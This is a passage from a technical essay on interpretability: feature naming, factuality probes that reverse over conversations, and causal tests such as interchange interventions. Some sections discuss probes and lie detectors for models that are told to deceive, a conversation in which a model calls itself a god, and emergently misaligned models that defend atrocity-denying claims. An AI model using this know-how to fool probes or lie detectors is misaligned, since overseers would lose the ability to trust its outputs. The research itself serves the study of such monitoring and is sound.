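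A name can also fail when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) studied this in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a rewording changes three features' strengths from 5, 3.1 and 3 to 5, 3 and 3.1, the second feature drops to zero although its strength has hardly changed. The paper found that failures were concentrated in rare features and were predicted by closeness to the cut-off. A feature's absence therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing what the feature stands for, because another feature may have narrowly displaced it.

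*SAGE* (2025) argues that a description written in one attempt often misses features that respond to several patterns, so it tests and revises several hypotheses about each feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without example texts. But this model learns from descriptions on Neuronpedia, and its score measures agreement with descriptions of the same kind, so it scores higher if it repeats a mistake those descriptions share.

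*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) notes that researchers still name features mostly from correlations. It also estimates how much each feature contributes to a probe's answer. Estimates for individual examples predicted the direction of a feature's causal effect better than averages over all examples did. We would expect this if a feature's effect varies with context, in which case a single name would hide the variation, as an average does.

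### A factuality direction over the course of a conversation

Collections of text differ in many ways at once. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed only the preceding conversation. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google.

The researchers prepared yes/no questions, about half of which had the correct answer "yes". Some were generic questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences). They gave the model each question once with each answer and recorded its activations at the answer token.

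The current input was therefore always "Yes" or "No", and because the questions were balanced, the input alone gave no information about whether the answer was correct. A probe could succeed only by detecting how the answer fitted the question, which is a combination of input and context, as in the exclusive-or task.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a linear probe on generic questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, the margin is

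margin = sum over questions of [ φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer) ]

If the probe gives the correct answer a score of 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If these scores change to −1 and 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe, on the whole, ranks incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. Changing both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the margin.

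In a warm-up experiment, the user told the model that it was "opposite day" and to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two scripted examples followed, and in one the model said that all Fortune 500 companies are based in Antarctica. The margin for other generic questions shrank after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way.

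The model had only received an instruction to answer wrongly, so Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their direction was closer to "the correct thing to say here" than to "factual". A small example shows how a probe could confuse the two. Let t be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let e be 1 for the answer that the conversation calls for and −1 for the other. Suppose the activation is the pair (2e, t). In an ordinary conversation e equals t, so true answers give (2, 1) and false ones give (−2, −1). A probe along the line between these points computes

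2 · 2e + 1 · t = 4e + t

which separates the answers perfectly. On opposite day e equals −t, so the result is −3t and every reading reverses, even though the second number still records the truth. To be right in both situations, a probe must give the second number more than twice the weight of the first.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, to find a direction that followed factuality in both situations. They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. In one, from an earlier paper that one of them co-wrote, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

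For the generic questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it became negative in both cases. The model's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
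| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% | not reported |

The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and after a few turns the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding an exchange where the model criticised its earlier answers moved the margin much of the way back, but it stayed negative.

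Fiction had a much weaker effect than the conversations. When the user asked for a story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote one, its readings on that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. Having the claims in the context was therefore not enough to reverse the readings.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also showed a reversal on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't use it for the conversations because it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

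The main probe read activations after the model had received an answer, so changing them couldn't affect that answer. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues therefore found a separate direction at the token just before the answer, which predicted whether "yes" was correct. With no earlier conversation, pushing activations along this direction made the model more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as with no earlier conversation. Testing a direction in one long conversation therefore doesn't show what effect it will have in another.

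### Premises and rearranged words

A truth probe's output should change with some context. Suppose a model reads that four children in a picture it can't see are playing in water, and then reads the statement "The children are wet." The first makes the second more likely to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probes respond to such premises in Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

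One of their probes for Llama 2 was trained only on science statements without premises. On average, it gave statements a 0.50 probability of being true when they appeared alone, 0.78 when a premise supported them, and 0.24 when a premise contradicted them.

The probe also responded to irrelevant context, about as strongly as to real premises. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated statements, and compared the resulting change in the probe's output with the change caused by a real premise. The ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated statements. These ratios count changes in either direction, so they don't mean that irrelevant text made statements look true. For a similar probe trained with premises present, the ratios were lower, at 0.52 and 0.58.

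Schouten and colleagues also changed the activations at premises while keeping the text the same. When they moved a premise's activations towards "false" along a probe's direction, statements that followed from the premise became less probable, by about ten percentage points at most, and statements that it contradicted became more probable. The model therefore used something along this direction when it processed the later statement.

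An instruction-trained OLMo model responded more strongly in its later layers to whether the text affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction training makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true. In the chakras conversation, the model's own earlier claims could have acted as premises.

Context can also change how the activations for familiar words relate to one another. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the random-walk task that Lubana and colleagues later used. The words in the task were unrelated in ordinary language, but their activations came to reflect the layout of the hidden graph that the walk followed. A map of word meanings drawn from ordinary text would no longer show which words' activations lie close together.

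As in Jerpelea's experiment, part of this pattern could come from simple traces of the previous word, because researchers in this task average each word's activations over many occurrences. For example, six words in a ring could have perpendicular vectors of length 1, with each activation equal to the current word's vector plus half of the previous word's, where the previous word is always a neighbour. If both neighbours precede a word equally often, the dot product of two words' average activations, which measures their similarity, is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.0625 for words two steps apart and 0 for words on opposite sides.

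Such traces would not fade as the walk continued. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that with some models and graphs the layout appeared early and then degraded, which traces alone can't explain. It also found that models have trouble using these layouts in a later task, so a model may have learned less than a clear layout suggests.

### Three explanations of a flipped probe

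After the chakras conversation, Lampinen and colleagues' probe ranked false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Changed verdict.** The direction still means "true", and the model now treats different claims as true.
- **Wrong name.** The direction always meant something else, such as "the answer expected here", which happened to agree with the truth in the training examples.
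- **Moved code.** The model still distinguishes true claims from false ones as it did before, but along a different direction.

The wrong-name explanation fits opposite day best, because an instruction to answer wrongly isn't evidence about whether sound travels through a vacuum. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that if a probe's training examples all come from contexts where the model should answer truthfully, the labels for "true" and "the prescribed answer" are identical. If such a probe does worse than chance when the model is supposed to deceive, that alone doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

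Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar mixture in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that users would expect false statements, and counted true statements as lies. They then measured how often a probe ranked an honest statement above a lie. With these labels, a probe that tracked only truth would score close to 0, and one that tracked only the expected answer would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55, which suggests that they partly tracked both truth and the expected answer.

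A probe trained on all of the data at once did well on every part of it, so a single direction was enough and the representation need not have changed between parts. This direction can't simply mean "true", because one part of the data counted true statements as lies. Pushing activations along it slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers, whereas pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth increased it. This suggests that the model may not use the direction whose name holds across the most contexts.

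The opposite-day examples only partly remove this problem from Lampinen and colleagues' main probe, because they rule out just one way for an expected answer to differ from a true one. The probe could still have been detecting what the current speaker would say. That would fit the argument between two copies, where the readings changed with the speaker. A real change of verdict would have had to reverse every turn. It would also fit the weak effect of stories, since a model that writes a story isn't claiming that the story is true. Lampinen and colleagues favor role-play over changed beliefs as the explanation for their results.

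Whether this differs from a changed verdict depends on whose verdict we mean. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. A probe that reverses when the model plays someone else is wrong about that belief, but it may be right about the role's verdict.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that probe readings moved much less when they openly assigned a role. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and probed false claims that those figures would have believed, such as that light waves travel through an aether. When the prompt described the character, the model always identified itself as that character, but the probe's readings for these claims stayed close to those for other false claims.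 If the probe's direction represented "what this speaker would say", the readings should have moved further.

The two experiments used different models, topics and probes, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly read the activation at the end of a statement in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues read it at the model's answer. Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting the statement in the model's own message made no significant difference, so position probably doesn't fully explain why the results differ. An open instruction to play Darwin is also more like a request for a story than like a conversation that gradually leads a model into a role.

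The clearest evidence that a model can change what it represents as true comes from further training. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. On a probe scale where a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1, the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in the misaligned Llama model. When challenged, this model defended its false claims 56 percent of the time. In models trained only on examples of a historical character's answers, scores for the character's false beliefs rose by 0.05, and the models defended them 14 percent of the time. The misaligned model's large change in probe scores came with a large change in behaviour, which we wouldn't expect if the feature had only been misnamed.

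Premises can also change a verdict without any training. In Schouten and colleagues' experiments, a supporting premise was a reason to treat the statement as true, and moving the premise's activations along the probe's direction affected later statements as expected. But random characters also had a large effect, which means the direction carried something other than truth as well, so its name was at best partly right.

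Training can also change the direction that encodes a feature. The harmful training rotated Llama's truth direction, and the cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.58 (1 would mean no rotation). Another method, which trained models more deeply in a character, gave an average cosine of 0.40. Those models treated some modern truths as less true than before. The old probe missed this because the truth direction had moved, but a newly trained probe detected it. However, all of these changes came from new weights rather than a new context.

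*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared four models' activations just before a true completion and just before a false one. The difference between the two activations is a truth vector. The paper measured the angle between the truth vectors for the same statement with and without relevant context. The vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers and became much more similar in the middle layers, but the angle never reached zero. It was larger when the context contradicted what the model had learned than when the context agreed with it.

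An angle above zero doesn't mean that an old probe will fail. If v and v′ are the truth vectors without and with context, a probe along v separates the true completion from the false one, in context, by

v · v′ = |v| · |v′| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. This is positive for any angle below 90 degrees, so the old probe would still rank the true completion higher. Context might, for example, add a new component to the vector and leave the old one intact. To explain a reversed probe, the code would have to turn by more than 90 degrees.

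In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the same probe failed on questions about chakras but still worked on generic questions at the same point, so the code for truth as a whole hadn't changed. It could have changed for that one topic, but then "true" would no longer have a single direction even within one conversation.

The steering result is harder to explain by a changed verdict. If only the model's verdict about chakras had changed, pushing its activations towards "yes" should still have made "yes" answers more common. They became less common, so the conversation must have changed how the later layers responded to that push, as "not" changed the effect of later words in the sentiment network. This could mean that the model now represented "yes" with a different direction, or that the original direction had never simply meant "yes". But Lampinen and colleagues steered with a different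 direction from their main probe's, at a different token, so this experiment doesn't show why the main probe flipped.

A probe that stays fixed throughout a conversation can't distinguish these explanations by itself. *Not One Belief* (2026) trains such a probe on the model's first answer, then uses it to track signs of truthfulness after the user replies. If the probe's reading changes, the model may have changed its answer, or the reading may no longer mean what it meant on the first turn. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a linear probe can succeed with very different underlying representations, and that a direction that works in familiar conditions can fail when conditions change.

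## Which tests show where the representational reading fails?

Lampinen and colleagues kept the questions the same, changed the conversation before them, and found that a factuality probe could fail. Researchers can similarly test the claim that an activation represents its current input by keeping that input the same and changing the earlier context. Tests like this need only recorded activations, and they show whether a reader could recover the input from them. Stronger tests examine what the network does with those activations.

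### Dividing the variance

The simplest test combines several inputs with several contexts, records the activation for every combination, and measures how much of the variation goes with the input. Here are invented values for one unit:

| Current input | After "she fed the" | After "he drew the" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 8 |
| dog | 2 | 0 |

The four values average 5. The rows average 9 and 1, 4 above and 4 below the overall average, and the columns average 6 and 4, 1 above and 1 below. Squaring these differences and adding them up over the four cells gives 4 × 16 = 64 for the input (rows) and 4 × 1 = 4 for the context (columns). The squared distances of the four values from 5 add up to 68, so the input accounts for 64/68, or 94 percent, of the variance, and the context for the other 6 percent. This leaves nothing for the interaction, the variation that only the combination of input and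 context explains.

A second unit could respond like this:

| Current input | After "she fed the" | After "he drew the" |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 10 |

Every row and every column now averages 5, so neither the input nor the context explains any of the variance by itself, and their interaction explains all of it. A value of 10 means "cat" after one opening and "dog" after the other. A reader can therefore identify the input exactly from the activation if they know the context, but otherwise learns nothing about the input from it.

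For a whole activation, one repeats the calculation for each number in the vector and adds up the squares. A large interaction shows that the input's effect on the whole activation depends on context, but the activation could still contain a stable direction. A small share for the input doesn't rule one out either, because the context may vary more.

A small interaction doesn't guarantee that a simple reader will succeed. In the one-number networks, the state is a sum, so the interaction is always zero. Over the eight histories of three inputs, the current input accounts for 76 percent of the variance with a = 0.5 and 41 percent with a = 0.9. A threshold always identifies the current input when a = 0.5 but sometimes fails when a = 0.9.

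The percentages also depend on which inputs the experimenter compares. Suppose "kitten" gives 9 and 7 in the two contexts of the first table. If we compare "cat" with "kitten" instead of "dog", the input's share drops from 94 to 20 percent, although the responses to "cat" have not changed. A claim that some layer is "94 percent input" therefore means little without a list of the inputs and contexts used to calculate it.

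### Testing a probe in new contexts

Researchers normally test a probe on examples it hasn't seen, but these often come from the same kind of text as the training examples. A harder test is to train the probe in some contexts, freeze it, and measure its accuracy in contexts it wasn't trained on.

Suppose we train a probe on the first unit after "she fed the". The unit's values for the two animals are 10 and 2, so we place the probe's threshold halfway between them, at 6. After "he drew the", the values are 8 and 0, and the same threshold still gets both animals right. For the second unit, we would place the threshold at 5 and get both animals wrong in the new context. A probe trained on that unit in the new context would get both right. When an old probe fails and a new one succeeds, the unit still carries the information but encodes it differently.

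A probe's failure to transfer to new text is, by itself, weak evidence that a state has lost information. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used probes to recover information about a change that the researchers had injected into networks with random weights. Without retraining, the probes were right 20.6 to 28.9 percent of the time on new text with numbered sentences, but only 11.1 to 12.2 percent once the numbers were removed. Removing the numbers also shortened the text and shifted the tokens' positions, which could have disrupted the probes even if the information was still recoverable.

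Probes trained on one phenomenon often transfer only partially to others. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and tested them on other grammatical phenomena. Many succeeded, but accuracy was higher when training and testing used the same phenomenon, on average by 6.64 percent at the end of the sentence and 14 percent at its critical region. The results support a shared signal for grammaticality, along with something specific to each phenomenon.

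When a probe partly succeeds in a new context, the result needs a baseline, because the two contexts may be similar in the property being probed. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) had Gemma 3 27B play seven personas and trained a probe on each one to predict how much it valued various tasks. When each probe was tested on the other six personas, its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.44 with their actual preferences. A probe that had learned only its training persona's tastes would also do fairly well on a new persona with similar tastes. But in all 42 pairings, the probe predicted the new persona's preferences better than the training persona's own preferences did. The probes must therefore have picked up something about the persona the model was playing at the time.

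Even perfect transfer can mislead if the input and the context are correlated in every text. If all the texts mention rowing before a riverbank and cheques before a financial bank, a probe for the sense of "bank" may be detecting the earlier word instead. The test contexts have to vary the earlier word independently of the sense.

### Arbitrary labels

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe might memorize that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb", without using any grammatical information from the activation.

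In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorizing a label for each word. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every context, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that got 97 percent of the parts of speech right and 90 percent of the random labels right would have a selectivity of 7 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy.

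Low selectivity is a reason to doubt that a probe reads grammar, but it can support a claim about the current input. To predict a word's random label in a new sentence, a probe has to identify the word from its activation, so a probe that succeeds in many contexts shows that the word's identity is readable. A threshold on the second unit in the tables would fail this control task, because no threshold on that unit separates "cat" from "dog" in both contexts.

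*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for ignoring context in this way. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorizes a label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem with its own probing method, which got 74.48 percent of the random labels right, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, the method was the worst in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels, and argues that this removes the need to tune a probe for selectivity.

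A control should test the specific explanation a researcher wants to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gave every state at the same position the same random label, and a second shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so they distinguished successful from unsuccessful states even when position was no help. A researcher who claims that an activation represents "bank" could similarly shuffle labels among activations that share a context.

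### A reader with only the text

Another comparison leaves out the activations. Some methods use a second language model, a verbalizer, to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answers contain anything the verbalizer could not have got from the original text.

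They used questions such as which currency a country uses. Patchscopes, one of the two methods they tested, inserts the activation at a single token into the verbalizer. The other method, LIT, inserts the activations at every token and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave the same kind of model the text and the question, without any activations. These are the average accuracies over six categories of question:

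| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The verbalizers could have been recovering the text and answering from their own knowledge. To see whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstruction to another model, which answered the questions. With activations from every token, this method matched LIT in several categories, including currencies, but not all.

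Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people, so that a verbalizer couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. When both the people and their attributes were made up, both methods scored zero. In another version, they gave the people realistic names and shuffled attributes such as nationality and favourite food among them. When a verbalizer read the activations of the model trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts more often than the shuffled ones.

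Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, with a verbalizer that had information about the invented people and a model that didn't. The verbalizer answered 12 to 50 percent of the questions correctly, depending on the method and the attribute. They argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. But each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses.

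These results count against using verbalizers to study a model's knowledge. They are compatible with the claim that activations represent the input, because a verbalizer that only repeats the text has presumably decoded it from the activations. But it may have decoded earlier tokens as well as the current one, so the experiment doesn't show that activations represent the current token in particular.

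Testing whether a property came from the current token requires narrower comparisons, with one reader that receives only the current token and another that receives only the context. If the context reader does as well as the probe, the probe's success doesn't show that the property came from the current token. In the French recordings, for example, a reader given only "elle a perdu les" could predict from "les" that the next noun is plural.

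A probe's advantage over a text-only baseline also depends on the test examples. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. On a set where the safe prompts deliberately contained alarming words, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That advantage would probably shrink where the words reveal the answer. Beating a weak text classifier also doesn't prove that the activation contains anything the text doesn't determine, since a better classifier might do as well.

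### Swapping part of a state

None of these tests shows that the network uses the information a probe extracts. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a probe can succeed on a state that has no causal role. In their alternative, the interchange intervention, a researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces part of its state with the same part from a run on a source input, and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

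Their example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that some part of its state holds the sum of the first two. If that part is copied from a run on 4, 5, 6 (the source) into a run on 1, 2, 3 (the base), the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect. An output of 15 would suggest that the part carries all three numbers, and an output of 9 would suggest that it carries only the third.

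To test whether part of a language model's activation represents only the current input, we could take "she rowed to the bank" as the base and "he walked along the shore" as the source, then replace that part at "bank" with its value at "shore". If the part represents only the current input, the model should continue as it would after "she rowed to the shore". We can run that sentence for comparison. If the model continues as if someone had been walking, the part also carries context. Using "she rowed to the shore" as the source couldn't reveal this, because its context is the same as the base's.

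The second unit in the tables would fail such a swap. Suppose the rest of the network has access to the context and uses it to decode the unit correctly. We replace the unit's state at "dog" after "he drew the", which is 10, with its state at "dog" after "she fed the", which is 0. The network then acts as if the man had drawn a cat, even though the current input is "dog" in both runs.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used swaps to separate the effects of context and current token in Llama 2 7B. They split single words into two tokens, so that "error" became "err" and "or", and "poor" became "po" and "or". At the second token, the input is "or" in both cases and only the context differs. When they moved the output of one early attention layer from the "poor" run to the "error" run, the state near the end of the network came to resemble the state for "poor". Over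 6,409 such pairs, the swap closed 53 percent of the gap.

When two words shared their first token instead, as "folder" and "food" do, swapping the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while swapping that layer's MLP output closed 53 percent. So attention brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second. The resulting state is for the whole word, so calling it a representation of "or" would leave out the rest of the word. Busigin and Pinter measured how similar the states were, not how the swaps changed the model's output. But more similar states did tend to give the same prediction. In the fifth of split words whose states were most similar to those of the intact words, the model's top prediction matched the intact word's 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the fifth whose states were least similar.

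A part of the network can be relevant even if swapping its activations has no effect, because the same information may exist elsewhere in the network, or other components may take over when the experimenter disturbs that part.

### When a learned part misleads

Researchers often don't know in advance which part of a state to swap. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search, which learns which part to swap by searching for swaps that produce the predicted outputs. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction.

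Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can find a part that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example has three hidden units. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network outputs x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

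When the network runs on 1, its units are (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the value from a run on 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally changes the units to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces the output for 5 without changing the third unit, the only one that normally carries the signal to the output. It does so because it transfers part of the difference in the disconnected first unit to the second, which is normally dormant.

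Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model adds "Mary", using the order in which the names first appeared. The researchers swapped states between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. In the table, 0 percent means a swap had no average effect on the model's preference, and 100 percent means it removed the preference. The "connected part" of a direction is what remains after removing the part that has no effect on the output of the next matrix in the MLP layer, or of an equivalent readout of the residual stream.

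| What they swapped | Change in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction looked important by itself, but swapping the whole MLP activation didn't help, and removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success.

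Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling the first result an illusion. They apply the check for disconnected parts to the third unit of the toy network, which obviously carries the signal. The unit's connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that swapping from 5 into 1 along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject a good direction.

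However, Wu and colleagues' calculation leaves the connected part shorter than the original direction. Makelov and colleagues define swaps along directions of length 1. If we rescale the connected part to that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes the check. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the problem worse, but here rescaling removes the problem. The misleading direction then passes too, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy example, which partly supports the reply. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP activation feeds into 768 numbers.

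Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They interpret a flip rate of 4.2 percent as a null result, and note that a swap can shift a model's preference a long way without changing its prediction. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that regularly moves the preference halfway is significant. The whole-activation swap seems more informative than either score, because if the MLP normally carried the order of the names, replacing all of its activity should have moved the preference in the right direction.

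They also object to an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model give the source's answer. Showing that it represents something general requires training it on many pairs and testing it on other pairs.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain why swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping all of it. If we divide a state into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole state. In the toy network, swapping the misleading direction raises the output by 4, swapping the direction that subtracts the second unit from the first lowers it by 4, and swapping the third unit raises it by 4, which gives the correct total of 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the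 whole only when the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it favours parts of the state that produce them. On one benchmark, it typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces, most of this excess disappeared. By the same reasoning, the higher score of the learned direction in GPT-2's residual stream (140.7 percent, against 123.6 for the whole state) doesn't show that it is a purer representation. Both results should be compared with the whole-state swap.

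Swaps can also put a network into states that no input would produce. In the toy network, the second unit never reaches 2 without a swap. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention often produce such states, which can activate hidden circuits. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests detectors for the harmful cases on examples where the researchers know which swaps work by the wrong mechanism.

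### Looking for mistakes

The last test avoids artificial states by looking for errors that the network makes naturally. If a state represents x, it should be possible for the state to indicate x, and for the network to act accordingly, when the input isn't x. Baker and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that grasps at empty air. A natural explanation is that some internal state has the effect it would have if an object were there.

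To run the test, a researcher fixes a readout of the state, collects inputs on which the readout is wrong, and then checks what the network does. The researcher has to fix the readout first because, if they inferred what the state indicates from the mistaken behaviour, the two would agree automatically.

The a = 0.9 network passes the test on the inputs 1, 1, 0, since the threshold reads its state as a 1 and the lamp lights. If the lamp had stayed off, the error would have been in our readout, not in the network. Baker and colleagues call a third possibility misuse, where the state can be correct and readable but a later stage responds to it wrongly. The errors of the person wearing prism glasses can also be described this way.

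Language models offer some promising test cases. Busigin and Pinter found that splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly affected Llama 2's predictions, which included "technology". Splitting it into "advance" and "d" led the model to predict continuations such as "raft" and "iet". They suggest the model treated the final "d" as the start of a new word, as in "draft" or "diet".

The behaviour fits an error about the word, but the evidence about the state is incomplete. The state differed from the usual one for "advanced", but that doesn't show that it resembled the state for a "d" that begins a word. One could compare it with such states directly, then swap in the state for the intact word to see whether the prediction "technology" returns. The model has identified the current token correctly, since "raft" and "iet" are sensible continuations of "d". The error seems to be in how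 it relates that token to the one before it.

Language models don't have to infer the token, so errors are more likely to show that a state represents a word, a meaning or a situation than that it represents the token. But a lack of errors about the token isn't evidence against the token reading, since a component could track the token and never fail. An error also doesn't completely settle what a state represents. For example, a frog that snaps at a piece of cardboard has made a mistake if its state means "food", but not if it means "small moving thing".

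### Combining the results

The tests support a conclusion more firmly when they agree, but some disagreements are also informative. In the table, a "fixed probe" is trained in some contexts and tested in others, and each swap takes its source from a different context than the base.

| Probe results | Results of swaps and errors | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed probe identifies the current input in new contexts, and a reader with only the context does worse | The network behaves as if the new input had arrived in the old context, and natural errors follow the state | This part represents the current input |
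| Same as above | Swaps have no effect | The current input is readable, but there is no evidence yet that the network uses it |
| A fixed probe fails, but a probe that also receives the context succeeds | Swaps work between runs with the same context and fail between different contexts | The state represents the current input only in combination with the context |
| A probe identifies a property of the whole sequence, and readers with only the token or only the context do worse | Histories with the same property have interchangeable states, even if they end in different tokens | The state represents that property of the history |
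| A reader with only the context does as well as the probe | The swapped part brings the source's context with it | The state represents something about the context, with no evidence for the current input |
| A fixed probe fails and a newly trained one succeeds | Not tested | The information is present in a changed form, and either reading may be right |
| A probe succeeds only on the kind of text it was trained on | A learned direction changes the output, but swapping the whole state doesn't | Neither reading has support, and the search may have created the effect |
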